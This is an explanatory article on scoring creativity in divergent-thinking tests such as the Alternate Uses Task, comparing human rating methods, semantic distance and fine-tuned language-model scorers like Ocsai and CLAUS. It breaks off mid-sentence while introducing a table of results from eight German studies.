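# Automated scoring of creativity in divergent-thinking tests: trained models compared with human raters

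## What does a divergent-thinking test measure, and how do people score it?

In a divergent-thinking test, people answer an open question with as many ideas as they can. Psychologists use such tests to gauge how readily somebody comes up with new ideas. Tests of convergent thinking, by contrast, have one right answer. In the Remote Associates Test, for instance, people look for a word that goes with three given words. The best-known divergent-thinking test is the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), in which people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. It is a revision of an older unusual uses test, and Macmillan's *Instructions for Guilford's Alternate Uses Task* credit it to the psychologist J. P. Guilford and three co-authors (copyright 1960). *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) still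 calls it the most popular measure of creative potential.

The AUT has no answer key, so someone has to judge how creative each idea is. For decades, a few research assistants usually rated a long list of responses. Models trained on such ratings now do much of the scoring, and patterns in those ratings, including errors and biases, carry over into the models' scores.

### Four measures from one list

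Suppose a person who sees the word "brick" writes four responses:

- build a wall
- prop a door open
- grind it up to make red paint
- heat it by the fire, wrap it in a towel and put it in the bed

Researchers can take four measures from this list, and EBSCO's *Assessment of creativity* gives the usual short definitions. Fluency is the number of ideas, which is four here. Flexibility is their variety, which scorers measure by sorting the ideas into categories and counting the categories. This list also scores four for flexibility, because its ideas fall under building, weight, pigment and warmth. If the person had written "build a barbecue" instead of the paint idea, fluency would have stayed at four but flexibility would have dropped to three. Elaboration is the amount of detail, which scorers often estimate by counting words. The wall idea has three words and the heated brick idea has sixteen.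 Originality is novelty, or more fully, how uncommon, remote and clever an idea is.

Elaboration and originality can come apart. "Bed warmer" names the same use as the sixteen-word response and has almost no detail.

Fluency is by far the easiest of the four to score, and many researchers have used it alone to measure creativity. Patterson, Barbot and colleagues (2023) object in *AuDrA*, a paper on scoring drawings, that a person can produce many common ideas. Flexibility adds little to fluency because the two are very highly correlated. Originality is what most people have in mind when they call a response creative, but it is hard to score.

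### Counting rare ideas

One approach is to score responses by whether they are unique within the sample. Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan formalised it in 1965, and *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) describes the procedure. Researchers pool everybody's responses to an object, then give 1 point to each response that only one person gave and 0 to all the others.

When only unique responses earn a point, a response's score depends on the size of the sample. In a group of 20 people, heating a brick to warm a bed may well be unique and earn a point. If 200 more people take the test and two of them give the same response, it earns nothing. Almost no response is unique in a very large sample, so a group looks less creative as more people join it.

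Rarity scores also overlap heavily with fluency scores, because someone who writes more ideas has more chances to write a unique one. In a reanalysis of Wallach and Kogan's data, the two scores correlated at .89. In the large norm sample for the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of creativity tests, the median correlation was .88. Correlations this high mean that the two scores share more than three quarters of their variance.

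Some researchers use a looser cutoff and count an idea as original if fewer than 5% or 10% of the sample gave it. Mark Runco, a long-standing defender of such methods, argued that originality scores still carry reliable information after a statistical correction for fluency. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, replied that people who list more ideas still have more chances to pass the cutoff, and that when originality and fluency correlate near .90, too little is left over to correct. Their argument is stronger than Runco's for the large samples, though they admit that many studies find small to medium effects of originality apart from fluency.

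They also dispute the claim that counting is objective. Before the counting begins, someone has to decide whether "make a brick path" and "make a brick sidewalk" are the same response, and which responses are too bizarre to keep. Without that second decision, an incomprehensible response earns a full point for being unique.

### Having people rate ideas

The other tradition relies openly on human judgement. Guilford's group already used ratings of remoteness and cleverness in the 1950s, but the best-known version is the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. People make something, such as a collage, a poem or a story. Experts in that field then judge every product independently, using their own sense of what is creative, without being trained or given criteria. The method rests on a definition that Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in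 *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, trace to Amabile: a thing is creative to the extent that people agree it is. Independence is therefore very important, because agreement among judges who have conferred proves little. In their critical review, *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries note the technique's reputation as a "gold standard".

This scheme is an awkward fit for uses of a brick, because nobody is an expert in them. Paul Silvia and colleagues therefore proposed a different procedure in 2008, and much of the later work on the AUT uses it or something similar. In their rejoinder, they insisted that the procedure was not the CAT, because it used novice raters and scored people on their two best ideas.

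The data came from 226 students, who had three minutes to list uses for a brick and three for a knife. The experimenters told them to be creative, which makes the scores more valid, and afterwards had them circle their two best ideas. Staff typed every response into a database, corrected the spelling and sorted the responses to each object alphabetically. The sorting made the rating blind, because a rater who came to the heated brick between "hammer" and "hold down a tarp" could not tell who wrote it, what else that person wrote, how long the list was or whether that person had circled it. Three research assistants with light training then rated each response from 1 ("not at all creative") to 5 ("very creative").

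Their guidelines named three qualities: uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness. *Thematic profile analysis reveals the explanatory power of themes in creative ideas*, a more recent study of engineering design problems, defined these qualities for its raters. It told them to treat an idea as uncommon if few people give it, but warned that a strange or unrelated idea may be rare without being original. Remote ideas are far from everyday ones. Clever ideas strike the rater as insightful or witty, and even a common solution can score high on cleverness if its author presents it well. An idea may be weak on one quality and still earn a high score overall. The raters practised on 44 items before the real task.

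By these standards, "build a wall" gets a 1. The paint and the heated brick should score higher, but how much higher depends on how the rater weighs the three qualities. The rater reports only one number, and Hass and colleagues point out that it is hard to work out the weights from it.

Researchers then average the raters' scores. Patterson and colleagues explain this using classical test theory, which treats each rating as a true value plus random error. If three raters give the heated brick a 3, a 4 and a 5, its score is 4.0, and as long as their errors are independent, the error variance of the average is a third of a single rater's. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all three raters share, such as a preference for long responses.

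To score a person, researchers average the response scores, either for everything the person wrote or for only the two circled ideas. The second option, top-two scoring, removes the advantage of a long list.

### Agreement in order and agreement in level

How well do raters agree? The answer depends on the statistic. Here are invented scores from two raters for the four brick responses.

| Response | Rater A | Rater B |
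|---|---|---|
| build a wall | 1 | 2 |
| prop a door open | 2 | 3 |
| grind it up to make red paint | 3 | 4 |
| heat it by the fire, wrap it in a towel and put it in the bed | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and its formula uses only each score's distance from that rater's own mean:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

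Both raters have the same distances, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The top of the fraction is 5 and the bottom is √(5 × 5) = 5, so *r* is 1, a perfect correlation, even though Rater B scores every response one point higher.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can register that gap. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall mean, the real standing of the thing rated, a constant bias of the rater, and noise. An ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the real differences, and it has two main versions:

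- consistency = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(noise)]
- absolute agreement = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(raters) + V(noise)]

In the table, the variance between responses is 1.67, the variance between raters is 0.50, and there is no noise. Consistency is 1.67 / 1.67 = 1. Absolute agreement is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.50), or about .77. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when raters differ in their average scores.

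Pearson's *r* is also unaffected by how widely each scorer spreads the scores. A scorer that gave these responses 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 would correlate perfectly with Rater A while using half the range, but the consistency ICC for that pair is .80.

Saretzki and colleagues collected eight studies of German AUT responses, all with trained raters and a common scale from 1 to 5, and reported ICCs from .786 to .902. These ICCs measure consistency, so they don't reflect differences in how severely raters score. They also describe the average of three raters; the equivalent for a single rater is roughly .55 to .75.

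Real raters differ in severity. Hass and colleagues had three lay raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, rescore responses from 80 people in the 2008 sample. For the brick, people's average scores from the new and original raters correlated at .80, so the two panels ranked people in much the same order. The new panel's mean was higher, at 2.32 compared with 1.69. Some of that gap may come from the wording of the new scale, which ran from "very obvious" to "very imaginative" uses. But the three new raters also differed among themselves, though they all used the same wording. Differences in their severity accounted for 26.6% of the variance in AUT scores, and their tendency to favour different people accounted for only 1.2%.

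Whether differences in rater severity matter depends on how the scores are used. A psychologist testing whether open-minded people have more original ideas needs only the order of the scores. A school that admits every child who scores above 3.5 also needs their level to be right, because a harsher panel would put some of those children below the cutoff. Level also matters when comparing the averages of two groups scored by different raters. If the same raters score both groups, constant severity cancels out, but severity that varies with the kind of response does not.

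### The price of human ratings

In the Greensboro study, 226 students gave 3,224 responses for two objects, and three raters scored each response, making 9,672 ratings. A large study with several tasks can need around 50,000 ratings, and Silvia and colleagues recommend finding at least three committed raters and setting aside several weeks. Rating need not be expensive, since the lay raters on Mechanical Turk rated 2,091 responses in two days and were paid $16 each. But with three raters and two objects, the reliability of a person's AUT score was .65, below the .80 that Hass and colleagues were aiming for. They calculated that four objects would be enough, which would mean more responses to rate.

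Other human scoring methods take less work but lose information. In snapshot scoring, a rater reads a person's whole sheet of responses and gives it a single score. This cut the Greensboro workload to 1,356 ratings, but personality traits then explained 15.5% of the variance in creativity scores, compared with 48.3% under top-two scoring.

Long lists also tire raters, which makes them less reliable. Raters sometimes disagree because they know different things. Saretzki and colleagues mention a response involving a guiro, which one rater may reject as incomprehensible and another recognise as a musical instrument. Instructions differ between laboratories as well, so a score of 3 in one study may not be equivalent to a 3 in another. Silvia and colleagues raised the idea of scoring responses with software in 2008, and guessed that most creativity researchers would be appalled.

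### What the score leaves out

A better scoring method, human or automatic, gives a better measure of how original a person's uses for a brick are, but that alone doesn't show that the person is creative. Patterson and colleagues cite some support for that inference, from studies in which rated originality correlates positively with creative behaviour and achievement outside the laboratory. But *Back to the basics* points out that the AUT looks nothing like songwriting or web design, and raises the possibility that the test largely measures what intelligence tests measure.

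John Baer, a psychologist at Rider University, went further in a reply to the 2008 proposal. He had used the CAT to judge many kinds of creative work, found little correlation between ratings of different kinds, and concluded that creativity is not a general ability that applies across domains. If he is right, no scoring method will fix the weak record of divergent-thinking tests. Silvia's group thought the true effects were probably larger than the published ones and hidden by measurement error. But they too described the tasks as simple exercises for assessing traits linked to creativity, not as a field of achievement.

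Scores do not even carry over fully from one object to another. In Hass and colleagues' data, people's originality scores for the brick and the knife correlated at only about .5, whichever panel did the rating. People taking the AUT also only have to propose ideas. Someone who suggests making paint from a ground-up brick doesn't have to grind the brick, test whether the powder makes usable paint, or paint anything with it.

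## How is a scoring model trained on human ratings?

A trained scorer starts from a list of ideas that people have already rated. A computer fits a model to the list so that the model's output comes close to the ratings, and the model can then score ideas that nobody has rated. Researchers did this long before language models existed. Goecke, DiStefano and colleagues, in *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German*, trace the approach to work that Paulus published in 1970, which predicted human scores on the Torrance tests from simple statistics such as the number of words in a response. The method was regression, and its simplest form is a straight line:

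predicted score = a + b × number of words

The computer finds the values of a and b that bring the predictions as close as possible to the human scores. Suppose these are a = 1 and b = 0.2. "Build a wall" has three words and gets 1.6, while the sixteen-word response about heating a brick for the bed gets 4.2. "Bed warmer" expresses much the same idea as the longer response, but it has only two words and gets 1.4, less than "build a wall". Counting words works to a degree because people tend to rate longer responses higher, but the formula would give these responses the same scores if the object were a fork instead of a brick.

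### Semantic distance

From about 2009, most researchers in the field turned to a method that uses the meanings of words and needs no human ratings. It draws on an older theory that creative thinking connects ideas that are normally far apart.

A program first turns every word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, by working through a large body of text. Yu, Beaty and colleagues, in *A mad method to assess idea novelty*, describe one set of vectors built from 37,651 documents, a mixture of school textbooks and literature. The program counted which words occur together and compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word. Words that turn up in similar contexts end up with vectors that point in similar directions, so the angle θ between two vectors u and v shows how closely the words are related:

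cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

semantic distance = 1 − cos θ

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the object is a shovel and the response is "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle between their vectors is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of .37, so the semantic distance is 1 − .37 = .63. "Dig a hole" would presumably make a smaller angle with "shovel" and score lower.

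The tennis-ball response has eight words, so researchers must get one score from eight vectors. They usually begin by deleting stop words such as "a" and "to", though the standard lists of stop words range from about ten entries to 300. They can then add the remaining vectors or multiply them together number by number. Instead of combining vectors, Yu's group proposed using only the word farthest from the object, a method they call maximum associative distance. If the object is a box and the response is "breakdance platform", the score is the distance from "box" to "breakdance".

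Researchers who don't program can get such scores from SemDis, a free web application that Roger Beaty and Dan Johnson introduced in 2021. The original version gives each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank account". *CAP* (Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, the Creativity Assessment Platform (CAP), whose version of SemDis uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The transformer adjusts each word's vector to the words around it.

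Semantic distance measures only remoteness, one of the three qualities that human raters are told to look for, and no version of it checks whether a response makes sense. CAP's *Understanding Semantic Distance (SemDis)* gives "coffee" and "astronaut" as an example of a distant pair. If coffee were the object in an AUT question, the answer "astronaut" would get a high score, although it isn't a use for coffee. Under maximum associative distance, people could raise the score of a dull answer by adding one unrelated word. Heinen and Johnson (2018) showed this problem by asking people for common, creative or random responses in a word-association task. The random responses had the highest semantic distance, and the creative ones fell between the random and the common.

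Distance also predicted the ratings of single ideas poorly. Sun, Gu and colleagues, in *A New Dataset and Method for Creativity Assessment*, collected about 7,000 uses for a bowl and a paperclip and compared human ratings with distances from seven language models. They used a statistical technique that removes some of the noise in both, which should raise the correlation, but it was still only .065 for the models with fixed word vectors and .293 for the models that take context into account. They concluded that researchers could not rely on distance to predict ratings. Open Creativity Scoring, a website that offers both kinds of scoring, now lists semantic distance under "Legacy" and recommends a trained scorer for new work. Semantic distance is still useful for comparisons with earlier studies, and CAP brought back the original SemDis in August 2026.

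### Putting the ratings on one scale

Training on human ratings is called supervised learning because every example comes with the answer the model should give. The main example here is a study by Goecke and colleagues, who document the whole sequence unusually well. They used a science question rather than the AUT. They told 1,272 students in grades 5 to 12 that a classroom was 4°C warmer than 19 years earlier, and asked for as many different reasons as possible. One highly creative answer was that a supernatural person from another dimension had made the sun hotter.

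The students produced 18,653 responses. To get ratings for training the model, the researchers hired 40 raters through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and gave each of them about 1,569 responses. They paid each rater $30 and expected the job to take two and a half hours, or less than six seconds per response.

Each rater had only part of the list, so a response that happens to land with severe raters gets a raw average that is too low. Goecke and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a graded response model, a statistical model that estimates the originality of every response and the severity of every rater at the same time. It has the form

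P(rater j gives response i a score of k or more) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j (θ_i − b_jk)))

Here θ_i is the originality of the response, b_jk is the level of originality at which rater j has a 50% chance of giving a rating of k or higher, and a_j is how sharply that rater separates good responses from bad ones. If a response has θ = 1 and two raters both have a = 1, a severe rater whose threshold for a 4 is 1 has a 50% chance of giving a 4 or higher, while a lenient rater whose threshold is 0 has a 73% chance. A 4 from the severe rater is therefore stronger evidence of originality and leads to a higher estimate of θ. The scorer is then trained to predict the estimates of θ instead of the raw ratings.

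Patterson and colleagues used a similar correction for CAP's own AUT scorer, but fitted it separately to each experiment. This removes differences between panels of raters, and can also remove real differences between groups of participants, because models of this kind normally set the average originality in the data to zero. If ten-year-olds took part in one experiment and professional designers in another, the average response in both would get about the same θ, and a scorer trained on the result could not learn that the designers' ideas were better.

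### Pairing, fitting and testing

The model needs the object as well as the response. "Door stop" is one of the most common uses for a brick but would be much odder for a bowl. Developers therefore join the object and response into a single piece of text. Sun and colleagues put the object first, then a separating marker, then the response. Goecke and colleagues had only one question, so they put the German for "A creative reason for temperature changes in a classroom is" in front of every answer.

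The next step is to choose a model. Most recent scorers start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, then train it further on rated responses, which is called fine-tuning. Patterson and colleagues explain that the earlier training speeds up learning and often gives a better final result, because the model does not have to learn what a brick is from a few thousand AUT responses. Goecke and colleagues chose XLM-RoBERTa, an open model trained on text in about 100 languages.

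Buczak and colleagues (2023), whose work Goecke and colleagues summarise, scored AUT responses with random forests and XGBoost instead of language models. Both methods combine many decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the data. A random forest builds its trees independently and averages them, whereas XGBoost adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Buczak and colleagues gave them simple features of each response, such as the number of words and the average word length, rather than the text itself, so their scorers are similar to Paulus's regression. Goecke and colleagues report that these scorers predict human ratings well. But a model with only those two features must give "door stop" and "moon dust" the same score, because both have two words with an average length of four letters.

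To fit the model, the computer compares its predictions with the human scores and measures the error with a formula called a loss. The usual choice for numerical scores is the mean squared error:

MSE = Σ(predicted − human)² / n

Suppose the human scores for four brick responses are 1, 2, 3.5 and 4, and an early version of the model predicts 2, 2, 3 and 3. The errors are 1, 0, −0.5 and −1. Their squares add up to 2.25, and dividing by four gives a mean squared error (MSE) of about 0.56. The computer then shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the MSE, moves on to the next batch, and repeats this thousands of times.

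A model that goes through the same responses too often begins to memorise them. Goecke and colleagues guarded against this by first merging identical responses, which left 13,423, and then splitting these at random into three parts:

- 9,400 for training
- 1,341 for validation, which means choosing the settings
- 2,682 held out for the final test

The researchers trained the model 230 times with different settings and kept the version with the lowest squared error on the validation set. That version had gone through the training data 11 times in batches of four responses. Because they used the validation responses to choose it, its results on those responses could overstate its accuracy. They therefore report a correlation of .80 from the held-out responses, which had played no part in any decision.

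### Predicting a class or predicting a number

Most trained scorers are regression models, which output a number on a continuous scale, such as 3.6. People often call them classifiers, but a classifier picks from a fixed set of classes, such as "creative" and "uncreative" or the five points of a rating scale.

A five-class classifier gives each class a probability. For the heated brick, it might output .05 for a score of 1, .10 for 2, .25 for 3, .40 for 4 and .20 for 5, and it would then choose 4. Standard training treats the classes as unrelated labels. If the true score is 5, the penalty is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on 4 or on 1, even though 4 is closer. With a regression model trained on squared error, the penalty is 1 for predicting 4 and 16 for predicting 1.

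The two kinds of model also need different evaluation measures. The most obvious measure for a classifier is accuracy, the share of responses it puts in the right class, but a model's accuracy can look much better than its correlation with human scores. In *Automated Scoring of Figural Tests of Creativity with Computer Vision*, Acar, Organisciak and Dumas (2025) trained a random forest to classify drawings from the two forms of the Torrance tests. It classified 79% of drawings correctly on one form and 81% on the other, but the correlations were only .57 and .54.

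Accuracy is most misleading when one class is much larger than the other. For example, two models might label 1,000 responses, of which people rated 900 uncreative and 100 creative.

| | Always answers "uncreative" | Looks for creative responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 900 uncreative | 900 | 810 |
| Correct among the 100 creative | 0 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |

The model with 90% accuracy is useless because it gives every response the same label. The other model has lower accuracy but finds 70 of the 100 creative ideas, so its recall for the creative class is 70%. It also labels 90 dull responses as creative, so its precision, the share of its "creative" labels that are right, is 70 / 160, or 44%. Any report of such a classifier's accuracy should also give the precision and recall for each class, along with the accuracy of always choosing the larger class.

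A regression model can also seem accurate when most responses have the same score. If human raters gave 900 responses a 1 and 100 responses a 4, a model that predicts 1.3 for every response is within 0.3 points of the human score 90% of the time. Checking the correlation between predicted and human scores reveals the problem, because a constant prediction can't rise and fall with the human scores.

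Sun and colleagues built a real classifier for the AUT, and their data show how few creative responses a researcher may have to work with. People had 90 seconds to list uses for a bowl or a paperclip, and at least two trained psychology students rated each response from 0 (invalid) to 4 (extremely creative). After removing the invalid responses, the researchers had 6,849 left:

| Average rating | Responses |
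|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4,167 |
| 1.5 | 1,717 |
| 2.0 | 666 |
| 2.5 | 188 |
| 3.0 | 92 |
| 3.5 | 15 |
| 4.0 | 4 |

A model cannot learn much about the top score from four examples. Sun and colleagues therefore made two classes, calling a response non-creative if its average rating was exactly 1 and creative if it was higher. This puts 61% of the responses in the non-creative class, a manageable imbalance, but it defines "creative" loosely. Nearly two thirds of the creative class have an average of 1.5, which typically means that one rater found no originality and the other found a little. Only 111 responses in the whole set averaged 3 or more, the level defined as original on the rating scale.

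The researchers fine-tuned three language models on these classes and picked BERT, an early transformer, for their main tests. On new responses for the bowl, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for always answering "non-creative". For the paperclip, the figures were 65% and 60%. These gains are real but modest. A prompted model, the version of ChatGPT available at the time, did no better than always choosing the larger class on either object. Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on one class. In cross-validation, where every part of the training data takes a turn as the test set, the RoBERTa model for the paperclip was right 68% of the time overall but found only 49% of the creative responses.

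### Ocsai and CLAUS

Anyone with a web browser can use two trained scorers for the AUT, Ocsai and CLAUS. Peter Organisciak and colleagues introduced Ocsai (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence) in 2023. Patterson and colleagues built CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) for CAP, which has also offered Ocsai since July 2026.

| | First Ocsai | Ocsai 1.6 | Ocsai 2 | CLAUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
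| Base model | GPT-3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | XLM-RoBERTa |
| Tasks | AUT | AUT and four others | AUT and four others | AUT |
| Languages in training | English | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Output | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 1 |

The first Ocsai was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Domanti and colleagues write that its developers trained it on 27,217 AUT responses from nine datasets. Open Creativity Scoring reports that a collection of the same size was used to evaluate it. Most likely, 27,217 is the size of the whole collection, which the developers divided between training and testing.

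Later versions of Ocsai changed the training data and the base model. According to Open Creativity Scoring's *Score with Ocsai*, the developers added other divergent-thinking tasks, such as listing the consequences of an imaginary event, then other languages. Version 1.5 ran on GPT-3.5. In *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5*, a post in the project's newsletter, Organisciak explains that its training sometimes withheld part of the available information at random, so that the model could better handle missing information from users. Version 1.6 is the same multilingual scorer retrained on GPT-4o-mini. Ocsai 2, which the website now recommends, runs on GPT-4.1-mini and aims to give responses with the same meaning the same score in every language. "Ocsai" in a study can therefore refer to any of nearly a dozen models, and results for one may not hold for another.

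A user sends Ocsai rows of text with the object first, such as "brick,door stop", and can add the language, the type of task and the full question. In a sample reply in Open Creativity Scoring's *API Reference*, this door stop has an originality of 1.4. A language model writes text, so getting a decimal out of it takes an extra step. By default, Ocsai looks up the probabilities of the most likely scores and returns their weighted average. With the invented probabilities for the heated brick above, the calculation is

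(.05 × 1) + (.10 × 2) + (.25 × 3) + (.40 × 4) + (.20 × 5) = 3.6

Ocsai therefore works internally like a classifier but outputs a score like a regression model. Its website describes fine-tuning on thousands of human-judged responses but doesn't name the loss. The usual loss for fine-tuning a GPT model rewards assigning a high probability to the correct next piece of text. Like the classifier loss described earlier, it doesn't account for 4 being close to 5.

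Patterson and colleagues developed CLAUS with 136,621 responses. Of these, 107,672 came from a study in 12 languages, and the other 28,949 were in English and came from two published datasets and the group's own earlier experiments. They adjusted the ratings for rater severity, removed exact duplicates and split the remaining responses 70/10/20 within each language. The model's input is a fixed English sentence that asks how surprising, creative, unexpected or interesting a use is, followed by the object and the response in their original language. Training ran for 52,500 steps of 16 responses each, or roughly nine passes through the training set. CLAUS did worst on Arabic and Hebrew, which had the fewest responses, and only one person had rated the Arabic ones. CAP advises users to translate responses in these languages into English before scoring them.

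Patterson and colleagues don't name the loss for CLAUS either, but they chose the settings with the lowest mean squared error for a companion model that scores engineering ideas. Squared error tends to pull predictions towards the middle, because when a response is hard to score, a prediction near the average has the lowest expected error. CLAUS's scores fit this pattern. When Domanti and colleagues converted them to a scale from 1 to 5, 85% of the human-written responses in their study fell between 2.72 and 3.52. The study's human raters put 92% of the same responses between 1 and 2, so a CLAUS score of 3 does not mean that a human panel would have given the response a 3.

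### Splitting by response, by object or by study

Testing a scorer on held-out responses shows how well it handles new data, but data can be new in several ways. Suppose a developer has ratings from ten studies, each with several objects. The simplest approach is to split by response, pooling all the responses and holding out a random fifth. Every object, study and panel of raters then appears in both training and testing. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts the same raters' scores for new ideas about the same objects. Goecke and colleagues split their data this way, as did Patterson and colleagues for CLAUS.

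Even this modest test can overstate how well a model copes with new ideas, because people often give the same responses. If "paperweight" is in the training data with its rating, the model will nearly always score it correctly in the test. Organisciak writes that earlier work removed only exact duplicates. For Ocsai 1.5, the developers also merged variants such as "Paperweight" and "Weight (paper)". When they used this stricter rule to test an older Ocsai model on English responses that were new to it, the model reached a correlation of .601, well below the .81 that the project advertises. Organisciak attributes part of the drop to the stricter rule and part to more varied data. Neither rule would match "door stop" with "prop a door open", which means the same thing but is worded very differently.

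Splitting by object is a harder test. The developer holds out every response about, say, the brick, and trains the model on the other objects. The model hasn't been trained on ratings that show walls and door stops are ordinary uses for bricks, so it has to infer this from its general knowledge and from what it learned about originality with other objects. CAP reports both kinds of test for its scorer of scientific ideas. The correlation with human ratings was .72 on new responses to familiar questions and .46 on questions left out of training. In terms of shared variance, that is a drop from 52% to 21%, so more than half of the scorer's success depended on training on the questions. The model may still have learned general features of creativity, which is how CAP interprets the second correlation.

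In the same test, the correlations for a baseline that used only word count hardly changed (.31 and .29), probably because word count carries no information about the question. Simple features like those of Buczak and colleagues should carry over to new objects in much the same way, whereas a language model's accuracy depends more on whether the objects are familiar. A comparison of the two approaches that splits the data only by response will therefore tend to favour the language model. People who build a test on CAP can choose from 15 AUT objects but can't add their own, partly so that the scorers stay accurate.

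When the developer splits the data by study, the raters, their instructions and the participants all differ between the training and test sets. This split most closely matches the situation of a researcher who uploads a new dataset to Ocsai or CLAUS. Organisciak notes that Ocsai 1.5 beat the older model on Polish after training on other responses from the same Polish dataset, and that the gap might shrink on a new one with new judges.

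Sun and colleagues ran several of these tests on their classifier. It scored new responses for the same object, then responses for the other object, and finally responses for a box and a rope from a separate study. The table gives the share of responses it scored correctly.

| Tested on | Trained on bowl | Trained on paperclip | Trained on both | Always the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | .79 | .73 | .76 | .70 |
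| Paperclip | .61 | .65 | .67 | .60 |
| Box (other study) | .64 | .72 | .69 | .58 |
| Rope (other study) | .62 | .61 | .62 | .51 |

The model trained on the bowl beat the baseline by nine points on new bowl responses but by only one point on the paperclip, a difference of three or four responses in a test set of about 350. Sun and colleagues still conclude that their models generalise well, citing the box and the rope, where every model beat the baseline by at least six points and most by ten or more. That test defined the classes differently, however. A response counted as creative only if its average rating was 2 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and as non-creative only if its average was exactly 1. This rule excluded the borderline responses in between, which made up most of the creative class in the bowl and paperclip data. The models may transfer to a new study, but leaving out these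 responses made the test easier.

Researchers who want to test a finished tool themselves may also have trouble finding responses it wasn't trained on. The Ocsai 2 model recommended on the website was fitted to all its developers' data, including the responses they had held out for their paper. Much of that data is public, so a well-known AUT dataset may contain responses the model was trained on. The developers keep a separate version, trained only on the training portion, so that others can reproduce the published results. For CLAUS, splitting the data differently would not show how the model scores ideas written by AI. Patterson and colleagues point out that people wrote every response in their training data, and they leave open how well the scores would match human judgements of AI-written ideas.

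## How closely do trained scorers agree with human raters?

Trained scorers agree closely with human raters on new responses from the datasets they were trained on, with correlations usually between .70 and .85. Correlations tend to be lower for responses from other studies, and they vary so much between studies and prompt objects that a single correlation is of little use for predicting agreement on a new dataset.

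### Held-out responses

Ocsai's developers advertise an agreement of .81 with human raters, measured on held-out AUT responses. Luchini, Moosa and colleagues summarise the experiment in *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives*. The developers fine-tuned several language models, and GPT-3 agreed most closely with the human raters. Its agreement stayed above .75 when they cut the training set to 6,000 responses. T5-base, an open model, reached .75, while semantic distance reached only .20.

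Scorers for other creative tasks do about as well. Goecke and colleagues' .80 for scientific ideas in German has a margin of error of about .01. In *Automatic Scoring of Metaphor Creativity with Large Language Models*, DiStefano, Patterson and Beaty compiled 4,589 metaphors for a boring class, a disgusting meal, a bad film or a messy room. Raters tended to give low scores to clichés about watching paint dry and higher scores to lines such as one comparing a film to a good-looking man with no personality. Luchini and colleagues used five-sentence stories that had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". One dataset had 997 usable stories in English, and another had 1,638 across 11 languages.

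| Task | Base model | Test responses | Scorer's *r* | Word count's *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas, German | XLM-RoBERTa | 2,682 | .80 | – |
| Metaphors, English | RoBERTa | 765 | .72 | .49 |
| Metaphors, English | GPT-2 | 764 | .70 | .49 |
| Stories, English | RoBERTa | 172 | .81 | .55 |
| Stories, 11 languages | XLM-RoBERTa | 1,638 | .72 to .87 | .26 to .63 |

For the metaphors, RoBERTa accounts for 52% of the variance in human ratings, roughly twice the 24% that word count alone explains.

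Among the 11 languages, Chinese had the lowest correlation and English and Polish the highest. Most of this ranking could be due to chance, because there were only about 150 stories per language. The 95% confidence interval runs from .63 to .79 for Chinese and from .67 to .81 for German. Luchini and colleagues also found that the Polish stories resembled one another more than those in any other language. This makes a held-out Polish story easier to score, because the training set probably contains a similar one.

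Ocsai's results for the AUT vary more between languages. *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5* reports .754 for German, .736 for English and .672 for Polish, but only .543 for Chinese, .463 for Hebrew and .273 for Arabic.

Two of these studies also held out a whole question. DiStefano and colleagues trained their models without the messy room question, and the correlations for it were .68 with RoBERTa and .63 with GPT-2. Luchini and colleagues withheld one set of three words and got a correlation of .80, almost the same as for familiar words. Both results look much better than CAP's on new science questions, where agreement fell from .72 to .46. Scoring stories may depend less on the question, because a scorer can recognise a dull plot whatever three words it has to include. The story test was also easier because the same 153 people had written the stories in the training set, so only the three words were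 new.

### Eight German studies

Saretzki and colleagues ran a more demanding test. Earlier tests used held-out responses from the same dataset, but this one used datasets that the researchers describe as independent. They pooled 49,391 German AUT responses from 2,320 people, collected by five research groups in eight studies, and analysed the 48,507 that remained after removing invalid responses. The studies used 15 objects, some in more than one study, which made 27 combinations of object and study.

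One study compared Ocsai 1.6 and CLAUS with a prompted model, GPT-4. GPT-4 was told that a creative idea should be both novel and effective, and was asked for a rating from 10 to 50. Its prompt included no rated examples.

Panels in different studies differ in severity, and people tend to have more original ideas for some objects than for others. A simple correlation across all the responses would have mixed these differences with the agreement between human and machine scores. Saretzki and colleagues therefore divided both sets of scores by their standard deviations for each object in each study, then fitted a regression line whose height and slope could vary by study and by object. Because the division gives both sets of scores a standard deviation of 1, the slope can be read as a correlation. The table gives each model's average slope for the German responses and for their machine translations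 into English.

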